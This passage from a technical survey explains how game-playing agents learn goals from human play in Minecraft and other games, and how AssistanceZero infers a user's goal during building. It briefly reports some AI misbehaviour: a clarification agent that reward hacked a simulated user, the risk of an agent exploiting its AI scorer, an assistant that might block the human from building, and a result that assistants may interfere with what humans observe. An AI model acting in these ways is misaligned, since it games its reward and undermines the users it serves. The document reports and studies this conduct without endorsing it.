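Here q is the encoder's distribution over goals given the whole recording, p is a second encoder's prediction from the earlier frames alone, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits how much g can add to what the earlier frames already reveal. If a player with an axe is standing in front of a tree, g needs to encode whether she will chop it down or walk past, but not every movement of her mouse. GROOT collected about twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood with the penalty as without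 it.

Experienced players compared videos of different agents on 30 tasks. GROOT's rating was 150 points above the best earlier agent's, which corresponds to winning about 70 percent of comparisons between the two, but well below human players' ratings. It did especially well on tasks with a procedure, such as "dig three down and fill one up", in which the agent digs down three blocks and then closes the hole above it with dirt. STEVE-1 did better at crafting, where the final scene is usually enough to identify the task.

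Cai and colleagues also made two 6.4-second videos for finding diamonds, one of digging down and one of tunneling at a constant depth. GROOT found diamonds in 4 of 25 attempts (16 percent), while STEVE-1, given visual prompts for the same two stages, found none. If the agents were equally good, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance of all four successes going to GROOT. The recordings of the agents' depth are stronger evidence of a difference. GROOT kept tunneling at the right level for a long time, while STEVE-1 soon drifted down and got stuck in the unbreakable rock at the bottom of the world.

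GROOT therefore lets a user specify manner, order and small quantities, as long as they fit in a short video. It doesn't help her rule something out, because a video of a player deliberately leaving the village alone looks like a video of a player who never thought about it. The agent's behavior also depended heavily on which reference video the researchers chose.

### GROOT-2: saying what the video is about

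A reference video shows more than the user wants the agent to copy. *GROOT-2* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a video in which a player walks forward underground and mines a diamond. An agent that copies the player's movements in a different cave may walk into lava. The paper calls this "mechanical imitation". The embedding can also carry so little information that the policy ignores it. GROOT's loss alone can't rule out either result.

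Their solution is to add text labels to some of the recordings. About 35 percent of the Minecraft recordings had one. For these, the policy also has to predict the player's actions from the text's embedding, and an extra term in the loss makes the video's embedding agree with the text's. If the label is "mine diamonds", this encourages the encoder to represent the diamond instead of the exact path to it.

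The clearest evidence that the labels help comes from a simulated robot that pushes colored blocks around a table. With the labels, GROOT-2 correctly followed reference videos in 76 percent of attempts. Without the part of the loss that uses labels, it succeeded in 10 percent, and the robot copied the arm's path in the video but ignored the blocks' colors and shapes.

In Minecraft, Cai and colleagues compared the systems on 100 tasks. The figures are average success rates in percent:

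| Tasks | VPT, no instruction | STEVE-1, text | STEVE-1, clip | GROOT, video | GROOT-2, text | GROOT-2, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 11 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 40 | 37 |
| Hunting | 20 | 9 | 10 | 28 | 43 | 48 |
| Riding | 7 | 54 | 38 | 26 | 46 | 51 |
| Breeding animals | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 20 |
| Crafting | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 18 | 27 |
| Mining | 7 | 6 | 10 | 22 | 37 | 36 |
| Interacting with objects | 21 | 53 | 40 | 57 | 55 | 63 |
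| Planting | 22 | 33 | 43 | 75 | 75 | 77 |

STEVE-1 looks less capable in these tests than in its own evaluation. Instructions helped it a great deal with riding animals and using objects, but it hunted less successfully than VPT did with no instruction. The developers of a rival system ran the comparison, and many of the tasks are harder than collecting dirt. Cai and colleagues also report that GROOT kept repeating the attack action when hunting, while GROOT-2 followed the animals.

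Labels can partly fix the problem with accidents. Someone who labels a recording "mine diamonds" leaves out the player's stumble on the way, so training emphasizes the stumble less. But labels describe what players did, so, like commentary, they tend to omit unstated rules, such as not damaging the village.

### ROCKET-2: pointing at an object

A sentence or a video from another world is a poor way to pick out one particular sheep. *ROCKET-2* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) lets the user mark an object in an image from their own viewpoint and choose an action, such as approaching, breaking or killing it. The agent has to find that object from its own position, even if it can't see the object yet.

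ROCKET-2 also relabels recordings in hindsight, but it bases goals on moments when a player interacted with something. A program finds these moments, identifies the object, and tracks it backward through the earlier frames. An object the player deliberately used or attacked is a better guess at her goal than whatever was on screen at a random moment. The method can still make mistakes, especially for the "approach" action. If a player has traveled far enough, the program takes the object in the center of her final frame as her destination, even if she only happened to be facing it.

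Imitating actions was not enough to teach the agent to match the two viewpoints. On three test tasks, a version trained only by behavior cloning succeeded 65 percent of the time. Training it to also predict whether the object was in view raised the rate to 71 percent, and adding the object's position on the screen raised it to 94 percent. The agent could also go around a house to find a hay bale that only the user could see. It sometimes lost track of distant objects or stopped one step short of them.

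The tests required the agent to choose between similar objects. In one, it had to kill a sheep in the right-hand pen, and killing one in the left-hand pen counted as failure. STEVE-1 and GROOT succeeded less than 20 percent of the time on most of these tasks. Pointing addresses this by giving the agent a specific target. It also gives a clearer stopping point, because a program can detect when the agent has broken the block or killed the animal. A user who wants ten logs still has to count them or have a program do it.

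Pointing at an object also requires an image of it. In *Attacca*, Seo and Yoon (2026) consider tasks where the agent must first find its target, so no image of it from that world is available. They argue that earlier agents learned to rely on the background because, in training, the goal image came from the same world as the recording. Their agent trains with images of the same kind of target from other worlds. It also learns to predict where the target is on the screen and whether it should search, approach or interact.

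Seo and Yoon tested mining, hunting and placing blocks, with the target out of view at the start. Attacca succeeded in 39.0 percent of mining episodes, 47.5 percent of hunting episodes and 47.0 percent of block-placing episodes. STEVE-1, which they retrained on the same recordings and gave text instructions, succeeded in 0.5, 5.5 and 0 percent. An episode failed if the agent interacted with the wrong kind of target on the way, such as by attacking a sheep when sent to hunt a cow. Any cow counted, so an agent that took one from a villager's pen would still have passed.

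## Cloning play across many games: NitroGen, Game-TARS and SIMA 2

Users of STEVE-1 and its successors have to specify a goal with a sentence, a clip or a marked object, because Minecraft players pursue different goals. In many other games, nearly all players share a goal, such as reaching the end of the level in a platform game or killing the boss in a boss fight. P(g | h) in the mixture formula is then close to 1 for that goal, so a clone of these players would pursue it without anyone stating it.

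*Pixels to Play* argues that cloning is easier to extend to many games than reinforcement learning, because a cloned policy needs only frames and actions. Reinforcement learning needs a signal such as the score, which programmers have to extract separately from each game, so most agents trained this way play only one.

### NitroGen: reading the buttons off the screen

*NitroGen* describes a policy that researchers at NVIDIA and several universities trained on 40,000 hours of online video from more than 1,000 games. Some players overlay a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the video, with each button lighting up when pressed. The researchers used these overlays as action labels, so they didn't need an IDM to infer the actions from their effects.

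A program first finds the controller overlay by comparing 25 frames from each video with about 300 pictures of controllers. A network then takes pairs of consecutive frames and predicts which buttons are pressed and where each joystick is on an 11-by-11 grid. To train this network, the researchers pasted controllers with random inputs onto game frames, which gave them 8 million labeled examples. On recordings from six games with known inputs, the network identified 96 percent of the buttons correctly, and its joystick positions had an R² of 0.84.

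The researchers covered the overlay before training the policy, because it would have shown the policy the player's input, as the dashboard light did in the driving example. They also kept only stretches of video in which the player acted in at least half of the time steps. Without this filter, the policy did nothing too often, as VPT's early clones had.

NitroGen looks at one frame and produces the next 16 actions. Its training method, flow matching, mixes the recorded actions a with random noise ε:

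x_s = (1 − s)ε + s·a

Here s is a random number between 0 and 1. Given the mixture x_s, the frame o and s, the network f_θ learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded actions by minimizing

‖f_θ(x_s, o, s) − (a − ε)‖²

During play, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in 16 small steps. Suppose half the players steer left around a rock and half steer right. A network that learned to output the average joystick position would drive into the rock. Flow matching can produce either turn, depending on the starting noise. But the user doesn't control the noise, so the policy still imitates a mix of the players it learned from.

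Users can't tell NitroGen what to do, because the researchers adapted the design of a robot model and removed the part that processes language. They left instruction-following to future work.

Their benchmark suits a policy of this kind. It has 30 tasks in 10 commercial games, with people judging success, and the researchers chose tasks in which the opening screen gives enough context to prompt the right behavior. The training data also suit the policy, since action role-playing, platform and action-adventure games make up 62.5 percent of the hours, while strategy and simulation games, which people often play with a keyboard, are less common. The researchers found no benefit in giving the policy more than one past frame, probably because the screen already provides enough context in these action games, unlike in the wood-gathering example.

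### What "up to 52 percent" compares

NitroGen reports an improvement of up to 52 percent on games the policy had not seen. This figure is not the policy's success rate, and it doesn't mean that the policy played a new game without training on it.

To measure the improvement, the researchers left one game out of the main training, then fine-tuned the policy on a limited amount of play from that game. They compared it with a policy of the same design that started from random weights and received the same data and computing time. The 52 percent is the relative increase in success rate on combat tasks in a 3D action role-playing game, after training on 30 hours of play. For example, if the policy trained from scratch succeeded at 25 percent of these tasks, the fine-tuned policy would succeed at 38 percent.

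The gain was 25 percent for navigation in the same game, but only 5 percent for tasks that depended on the game's own mechanics. In a second game, which is seen from above at an angle and had less similar material in the training data, the average gain was 10 percent. Recordings from other games therefore helped most with skills that many games share. The experiment doesn't test whether these recordings also help a policy work out what a particular user wants, because the objective of every task could be inferred from the screen.

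### A fixed objective in Quake

If varied goals were the only obstacle to cloning, a clone should do well in a game with one objective. *Cortex* (Malyshau, 2026) tested this on the first level of Quake, a 1996 shooter. The player has to get past doors, a wall button, lifts and enemies to reach an exit. The game engine registers when the player finishes the level, so success is unambiguous.

Cortex learned from about 475 hours of Quake play with recorded keys and mouse movements. The recordings came from P2P, the project in which Yue and colleagues cloned play from many 3D games and released their data and models. Cortex adds a small trainable network to a fixed image-recognition network. Its input is four frames covering 0.3 seconds, with no map or goal.

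Malyshau ran 40 two-minute episodes with Cortex, and five each with NitroGen and the 150-million-weight version of P2P:

| | Cortex | P2P | NitroGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 475 hours of Quake | Over 8,300 hours, many games | 40,000 hours, over 1,000 games |
| Finished the level | 0 of 40 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Got through the opening rooms and down past the gate | 40 of 40 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
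| Killed at least one enemy | 38 of 40 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Died | 33 of 40 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The comparison is weak evidence about which design is better. P2P and NitroGen learned many games instead of specializing in Quake, and five episodes is a very small sample. NitroGen also outputs gamepad controls, which Malyshau had to translate into keys and mouse movements with an untested scheme that had no jump button. The result for Cortex is more reliable. It had no successes in 40 attempts, so its true completion rate is probably below about 9 percent.

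Cortex started the level much as a player would, without being told to look for the exit. Its failures are consistent with compounding error. It often ended up staring at a nearby wall or at water, and most episodes ended in death. The recordings contain people recovering from similar positions, but Malyshau notes that those people may turn in different directions. This can happen even when they all want to reach the exit, because they came from different places, and a policy with 0.3 seconds of memory has no record of where it came from.

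Giving the policy a more detailed view of each frame reduced deaths from 33 to 17 in 40 episodes, but the policy then got past the gate in only 35 of them and still never finished the level. Several other changes improved its predictions of recorded actions without consistently improving its play. Stating the goal would add little here because the objective was already clear. Malyshau proposes collecting corrections from people who take over when the policy gets stuck, as the P2P researchers had already done.

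### Game-TARS: instructions after the habits

*Game-TARS* covers a wider range of games and lets users state a task. ByteDance built the agent on a model that already understood images and text, then trained it on more than 20,000 hours of play. The full collection covers over 500 games. The researchers also trained it on general material, such as questions about images, and on recordings of agents writing code or using desktop programs.

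All the games use the same three actions: moving the mouse by (dx, dy), clicking a mouse button and pressing keys. The agent therefore needs no special command for "craft" or "attack", and the researchers can combine recordings from different games. With little data, an agent using these actions performed worse than one using commands that point at things on the screen, but it improved more as the data grew.

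The second stage of training focuses on following instructions and uses about 2,000 hours of play. Every recording comes with a written task, and the policy learns P(a_t | I, A, o_t), where I is the instruction, A describes the available controls and o_t is the current frame. By this stage, the model already had a strong bias toward common keys such as W, which usually means "forward", and it sometimes pressed them regardless of the instruction. Similarly, captioned VPT made a stone pickaxe when instructed to make a wooden one.

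To break these habits, the researchers randomly changed the keys in the recordings. They might replace W with X throughout a recording and state in the prompt that X means "move forward". The model then has to read the controls in the prompt to know which key to press, but this may do less to make it read the task. If nearly every player in a given scene moves forward, the model can predict that from the screen and use the prompt only to look up the key.

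The agent also writes short thoughts before some of its actions. It first learned this from the think-aloud recordings, but some players stopped playing to talk, so their thoughts coincided with inaction. In the second stage, the researchers looked for moments when the agent predicted the wrong action without writing a thought. They had it write a thought and predict again, and kept the thought only if the new prediction matched the player's action.

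That filter selects thoughts that lead to the recorded action, which may not be the thoughts the player had. If she dug down to get dirt for a wall, "I need to find stone" would also predict the dig and could pass the filter. The problem that many goals fit the same behavior therefore also affects the agent's explanations, although a user can remove some of the ambiguity by stating the task at the start.

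### What the extra games bought

In Minecraft, the researchers tested Game-TARS on more than 800 tasks, each with its own written instruction. The best reported version succeeded in 72.0 percent of tasks that involve exploring and handling objects, 55.4 percent of menu tasks, such as crafting, and 66.1 percent of fights. STEVE-1 scored between 3 and 8 percent on the same three groups.

Recordings from other games accounted for part of this. Adding 200 billion tokens (units of training data) from them raised the success rate in Minecraft from 42 to 65 percent, and also adding the general material and the computer work raised it to 72 percent. Training on recordings of other games can therefore make an agent better at Minecraft tasks, but in the tests it was still told which task to do.

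The researchers also tested the agent on four browser games it had not trained on, which involved racing, jumping, running and flying. It beat people new to the games in the jumping and flying games, based on best scores from at least five runs by the agent and at least four human players. The games paused while the agent computed its next move. The prompt gave the basic rules, and the objective of each game is easy to recognize. In a version of the shooter Doom, the agent outscored the general-purpose models of the time, including GPT-5, on most of the four maps.

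The value of thinking depended on the game:

| When the agent thinks | Minecraft success | Doom reward | Score in 2048, a number puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55% | 13.2 | 445 |
| At selected moments | 63% | 11.5 | 924 |
| At every step | 45% | 7.2 | 986 |

In Doom, the agent did best without thoughts. When it thought at every step, it sometimes wrongly concluded that it had finished and stopped acting. Playing a shooter mainly takes fast reactions to what is on the screen, whereas a crafting task requires the agent to keep track of something it cannot see. Thinking also helps in 2048, where the objective is as fixed as in Doom, so it helps with planning as well as with remembering a goal.

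### SIMA 2: players, Gemini and a second Gemini

In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team describes an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language, including indirect ones such as "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato." The agent is a small version of Gemini, DeepMind's general-purpose model, with further training on seven commercial games and three research environments. People and Gemini contributed different parts:

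| Part of the system | Source |
|---|---|
| Keyboard and mouse actions | Paid human players |
| Instructions for those actions | The players afterward, or a second person during play; Gemini adds more |
| Reasoning and conversation | Gemini Pro, from a small set of successful recordings |
| Tasks for the main reinforcement learning stage | Mostly people, with programs that check success |
| Tasks for self-directed practice | Gemini |
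| Scores for that practice | Gemini |

Some players recorded themselves first and described their actions later. The SIMA Team acknowledges that these descriptions aren't causally tied to what the player intended. In the other method, a "Setter" watched the screen and gave live instructions to a "Solver", who alone controlled the character. Like a user's instructions, the Setter's are requests made before the action, so they avoid the main weakness of video commentary and hindsight labels. However, they still reflect what the Setter wanted, which may differ from what a user wants.

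The recordings contain no thoughts or conversation, so the team had Gemini Pro write them to match what happened on screen. These examples also show the agent standing still after it finishes a task, which STEVE-1's training left out. Some tests check this by limiting how much the agent may do after it succeeds.

SIMA 2 benefited from both its game training and the Gemini model it was built on. Without the game training, the small Gemini model succeeded in 3.2 percent of the automatically scored tasks in the training environments, and the larger Pro model in 7.0 percent. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of SIMA 1, which had also learned from human play but had learned language only from the words attached to the recordings. SIMA 2 also came close to the success rate of experienced players under the same time limits.

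The team tested SIMA 2 in Minecraft, which was not among its training games. It completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in two. People who had never played Minecraft succeeded in about 19 percent of a smaller selection of tasks on their first attempts. The researchers suggest that Gemini's existing knowledge of Minecraft may have helped SIMA 2.

### Who scores the practice

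SIMA 2 can also practice in a new game without more recordings of human play. One Gemini model proposes a task that seems achievable, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts.

The researchers adjusted Gemini's scoring instructions until its scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of videos in a small dataset. The instructions also cover how directly the agent works, so unnecessary actions can lower the score. The Gemini scorer is still a reward function, but it is defined by written instructions and a network's weights, so nobody has to program a separate check for every task.

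In ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on, the agent at first completed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of experienced players. But the scores came from the same Gemini model that provided the training signal. An agent that had learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes would also score well, so the comparison with people is weak evidence of skill.

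A separate test provides better evidence of real improvement because a person can check the result without the scorer. After the agent practiced on tasks that Gemini proposed, the researchers gave it their own instructions to see how far it could progress in ASKA. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

In principle, the same method could score a request for a nice house, because the scorer accepts any task that someone can put into words. But the ASKA tests used only fixed tasks with outcomes that people would mostly agree on, and the scorer's instructions reflect the choices of the people who compared the videos. During practice, Gemini chose tasks to improve the agent's skills, so no user was present to state a preference.

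### One scene, two tasks

A clear way to test whether an agent needs a stated goal is to change the goal and keep the screen the same. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes such tasks in the training of its agent, Script2Play. In one pair of tasks, the agent sees the same red and blue targets but has to shoot all the red ones in one task and all the blue ones in the other. Shooting the wrong color counts as failure.

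Suppose a policy without instructions goes for red with probability p and for blue with probability 1 − p. Even if it never misses, its average success over the two tasks is

½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

With k equally common tasks that conflict in this way, the ceiling is 1/k. More recordings can improve the policy's aim but can't raise this ceiling. When a game's screen implies only one objective, k is 1 and the ceiling is 100%. NitroGen selected tasks of this kind. On open ground in Minecraft, k could be in the dozens.

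Liu and colleagues scored several agents from 0 to 1 on five games with instructions. NitroGen averaged 0.064 and P2P 0.037. On the three games where they also report random play, NitroGen averaged 0.060, P2P 0.029 and random play 0.032. The lack of a stated goal can't fully explain these low scores, because one of the three games is an obstacle course, where the way forward should be fairly clear. The games were also new to both policies, and NitroGen had to use a gamepad.

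The comparison on instructed Minecraft tasks includes newer general-purpose models:

| Agent | Play used in training | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| VPT | About 70,000 hours | 3.5% |
| STEVE-1 | About 70,750 hours | 5.0% |
| Game-TARS | About 22,000 hours, including 560 of Minecraft | 64.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not listed | 68.9% |
| Script2Play | 150 hours of scripted play | 69.6% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Not listed | 74.3% |
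| Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 82.7% |

VPT can't receive instructions, so its low score is expected. STEVE-1 can, and it trained on far more hours of Minecraft than Game-TARS. The agents that score well all build on models that had already learned from large amounts of text and images. These comparisons are between whole systems of very different sizes, so they don't isolate the effect of language, but they do show that hours of play poorly predict how well an agent carries out a stated task. They also give context for the low scores of unmodified Gemini models in the SIMA 2 tests, though those tests used other games.

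Script2Play trained its policy without any recordings of people. A language model wrote small games, programs that play them, and programs that check the result. The playing programs can read the exact position of every object, but they act through the keyboard and mouse. Liu and colleagues then trained a policy to clone this scripted play. In a separate experiment, they compared cloning scripted play with cloning 8.7 hours of human Minecraft play on the same tasks. The policy cloned from scripts did better by roughly 10 to 18 percentage points on tasks that neither policy had trained on. Scripts work on the stated task from the first frame, without the wandering, pauses and side activities found in human play.

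The advantage depends on a written test of success, which is easy to provide for red targets but not for a nice house. *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) instead pairs recorded gameplay with instructions covering shorter and longer stretches of time in 21 big-budget games.

Scripts can also miss things that players do without being asked. On two of the Doom maps, the instruction mentions only killing enemies, but the agent also has to find health and ammunition to survive. Script2Play scored 17.0 and 4.1 on these maps, while Game-TARS, which learned largely from people, scored 18.9 and 10.0. Liu and colleagues attribute their lower scores to the unstated subgoals and to their policy's single-frame input, which leaves it unable to remember where it has searched. Human recordings may have taught Game-TARS to look for supplies, but its longer memory and larger model could also explain the difference.

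## AssistanceZero: inferring one user's goal during play

A user can also show an agent what she wants by starting to do it. When she lays the first row of a wall, an assistant that knows what houses usually look like can guess some of the rest and help. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to do this in a simplified version of Minecraft. The user has a particular house in mind, and the assistant has to work out which one from the blocks she places and breaks.

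### A shared reward that only the user knows

The researchers treat building together as an assistance game, in which a human H and an assistant R receive the same reward but only the human knows what it depends on. At each step both players act, and both receive

R(s, a^H, a^R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a^H and a^R are the two actions, and θ describes the human's goal. The human's policy, π_H(a^H | s, θ), takes the goal as an input, while the assistant's policy, π_R(a^R | h), takes only the history h of states and actions. The best assistant for a given human policy earns the pair the most reward on average over the goals people might have, with later rewards counting for less. Alan Fern and colleagues described such games in 2014 and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, but most experiments since then had used tiny worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer.

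In the house-building game, θ is a complete blueprint. It gives the right block type, out of ten including air, for every position in an 11-by-10-by-10 grid. Let d(s, θ) be the number of blocks that someone still has to place or break to turn the current state into the blueprint. The reward for a step that leads to state s′ is then

d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

A correct action adds 1 point to both players' scores, and an incorrect one subtracts 1. This is a hand-written reward function, and a program can easily compute it given θ. Nobody has to define what makes a house nice, because the user's blueprint already reflects her taste.

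The players share the reward so that a block is worth the same whoever places it. In one experiment, the researchers instead rewarded an assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by stopping the human from building so that it can do the work itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, since the assistant's reward depends on the user's real goal and not on the user's rating. But Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues proved in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that when the players can see only part of the world, the best assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even if the human plays optimally. The formal version of the house-building game lets both players see the whole grid, so this result doesn't apply to it directly.

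### What the first blocks rule out

Suppose, for illustration, that a user could want only four buildings, and that all four have a front wall starting at the same corner. She begins at that corner and works along the wall:

| Building | Probability before she starts | After a first block of stone | After she places the fifth block of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone hut, four blocks wide | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0 |
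| Stone tower, four blocks wide | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Stone hall, seven blocks wide | 0.20 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Wooden cabin, seven blocks wide | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The first block rules out the cabin, and the fifth rules out the two narrow buildings. In general, the update is

P(θ | h) ∝ P(θ) × Π_t π_H(a_t^H | s_t, θ)

The first term, the prior, represents how common each building is. The second is the product of the probabilities of the user's actions if θ were her goal, so it requires a model of how people build.

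The assistant can help before it knows which building the user has in mind. After the first stone block, the next three blocks of the row are stone in every building that remains, so placing each one is certain to earn a point. The fifth block belongs only to the hall, so placing it would earn an average of 2/7 − 5/7, or about −0.43 points. The assistant should therefore place those three blocks and leave the fifth position to the user.

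If she turns the corner after the fourth block instead, only the hut and the tower remain possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Building the hut's low roof would earn 0.6 points per block on average. But the lower walls are the same in both buildings, so the assistant does better to build those first and see what the user does in the meantime.

Real users make mistakes. If people pick the wrong material 5 percent of the time, a first block of stone lowers the probability of the wooden cabin to about 2 percent instead of zero, and a few wooden blocks can raise it again. If the model did not allow for mistakes, one slip would permanently rule out the building the user wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) formally makes the general point that the assistant's change of belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the action it observes.

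### Predicting the house and planning around it

The actual game has more than 10^400 possible blueprints, too many to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to predict the blueprint. In each training episode, a program picks a house, a simulated user builds it, and the assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. Because the program has the blueprint, it can train the network to predict that blueprint from the episode's history. The houses come from CraftAssist, an earlier project in which people built any house they liked. The researchers set some of the houses aside for testing.

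The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An assistant that doesn't know the plan usually places the wrong block, so early in training it mainly learned that building loses points, and it came to build little or nothing. Even with several adjustments, the best PPO assistant built only 7 percent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which uses a network to guide a search through possible moves. The AssistanceZero network has four outputs:

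- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the reward still to come
- the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house
- a prediction of the user's next action

To choose an action, the program simulates one, samples a likely response from the user, and works out what the grid would look like. It scores the result by averaging over the blocks that might belong there. During training, the search repeats this simulation 100 times per step, and the program then trains the network to favor the actions the search chose most often. In the same test as PPO, the resulting assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the simulated user's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well without the search at test time, so its advantage came from training rather than extra computation during play.

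This kind of training also avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a clone treats its own actions as evidence of the goal. In AssistanceZero's training episodes, the assistant never has the blueprint, so its actions carry no further information about the blueprint given the history. Laidlaw and colleagues also use this fact to make their reward estimates less noisy. The network's input includes which player last changed each position, so it can learn to interpret the user's blocks differently from the assistant's.

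### A clone as a stand-in for the user

The simulated user has to build roughly as people do. To create one, the researchers recorded 18 episodes of five people building houses, with the blueprint visible to them as a transparent overlay. In half of the episodes they built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers then cloned the builders, giving the policy the blueprint as an input. They compared the clone with policies trained only to maximize the reward:

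| Model of the builder | Error in predicting people's actions (cross-entropy) | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Behavior cloning | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Behavior cloning plus planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-trained builders were too fast and built in ways that people don't. The clone predicted people's actions best but finished much less of the house, even with a complete blueprint, which the researchers attribute to compounding error. The last model uses a method called piKL to search for actions that earn reward while staying close to the clone's behavior. It predicted people's actions almost as well as the clone and built at nearly the speed of people, so the researchers used it to train their main assistant.

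Assistants trained with the piKL models did best when tested with users other than the ones they had trained with, and those trained with the purely reward-driven builders did worst. Copying people's habits and mistakes is a weakness in an agent that is supposed to do the work, but it is useful in a model of the person receiving help. VPT's foundation model would need a goal input to serve as such a model. Hindsight relabeling could perhaps supply one by treating the finished building in a video as the player's blueprint.

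### What the imitation assistants learned from

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. The first, which they call the pretrained assistant, works like autocomplete. They had the cloned builder play 10,000 episodes alone, deleted the blueprint from the recordings, and trained a network to predict the builder's actions without it. As an assistant, this network mostly acts when it assigns a high probability to a particular next action by the builder.

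The second assistant started from the first and then learned to copy the experienced player who had helped in the original recordings, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings and kept the one whose assistant built the most.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Simulated user's actions | Helpfulness rating from real users (1 to 5) |
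|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 2.3% | 240 | Not tested |
| SFT | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

The difference is large, but the assistants learned from very different material. The SFT assistant copied nine episodes of expert help, and the pretrained one learned from an imitation of five people's play. AssistanceZero practiced with a simulated user for about eight million steps, and its training used the correct blueprint for every episode. In the simulated test, it also worked with the same user model it had trained with. The results are good evidence that this kind of practice beats imitating a few recordings. They don't show how well an assistant would do if it could imitate thousands of hours of people helping each other, as VPT did with people playing alone.

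The pretrained assistant may also have suffered from self-delusion. In its training data, a builder with a blueprint placed every block, but during the test, some blocks were the assistant's own guesses. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test for this, and the effect may have been small because the assistant built so little.

The AssistanceZero paper does not test an assistant trained on human preferences, partly because it is hard to judge whether one step to the left is more useful than one step up. The BASALT judges avoided this difficulty by comparing whole videos, so such a test seems possible, though expensive.

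### Sixteen people and a blueprint

The human study had 16 participants, each with a different house from the test set. Each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, then once each alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human assistant. The researchers varied the order of the last four builds so that practice wouldn't favor any condition, and didn't tell participants which assistant they were working with. Only the participants could see the blueprint, and Laidlaw and colleagues state that none of the assistants, including the human one, had seen the houses before.

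Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided p < 0.05). The ratings in the table have 90 percent confidence intervals of 0.3 to 0.5 points on either side, so AssistanceZero's lead over the SFT assistant is clear even with so few people. Laidlaw and colleagues describe their assistant as nearly as helpful as the expert in one place and call the gap sizeable in another. The gap is 0.9 points on a five-point scale, so "sizeable" is the better description.

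Participants were impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. In one case, it had built the stone walls one block too high. When the user broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant helped her break the others. We would expect this from an assistant that predicts the whole blueprint, because walls are usually level, so one broken block makes it likely that the entire top row should be removed. The assistant also dug out a foundation that a user had outlined, and continued a roof while the user worked on another part of the house.

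The blueprint makes the study easy to score, but it also means every participant knew exactly what she wanted to build before placing the first block. Someone who starts with only a rough idea of a nice house has no θ for the assistant to infer.

### What someone has to supply

The method needs a collection of likely goals. All the houses used for training and testing came from the same source, and the researchers shrank the larger ones to fit a space of 9 by 8 by 8 blocks. The study didn't test how the assistant handles a goal it never saw in training, such as a bridge. Inferring a goal from behavior also requires assumptions about people, which the prior and the user model supply.

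The world is much simpler than the one VPT played in. The assistant receives the type of every block directly instead of having to recognize it on a screen. It moves one position at a time and never has to craft anything or survive the night. Participants played in real Minecraft, but a program translated their actions into grid moves. Both players have unlimited blocks, although the researchers point out that this makes helping harder in one respect, because the assistant can't help just by gathering materials. The blueprint covers every position in this small world, so there are no unstated rules about things such as a neighboring village.

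Errors in the user model can affect any assistant trained this way. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying assistance games to chatbots, with a language model playing the user. Others have since trained chatbots with simulated users, for example in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026). *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that the user determines what happens after each of the assistant's actions, so training with a simulated user who reacts unlike real ones amounts to training in the wrong environment.

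*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent trained with a simulated user that was too cooperative. Whenever the agent asked if there was anything else the user would like to add, the user revealed the next part of its hidden goal. The agent learned to ask that question over and over, which earned high rewards in training but failed on tasks that required precise questions. The researchers regard this as reward hacking and switched to a stricter simulated user for training.

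### Goals that change, and assistants that don't guess

Users can also change their minds. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) criticize existing assistance games for assuming that the user has one fixed goal from a predefined set. In their example, someone asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for 12, and later adds that it must contain no dairy. Their system keeps a list of possible goals in ordinary language and adds, removes and ranks them as the conversation continues. A Minecraft assistant would need something similar if its user decided halfway through building to add a second floor. If it assumed a fixed blueprint, it could interpret her new blocks only as mistakes or as signs that it had misjudged the original plan.

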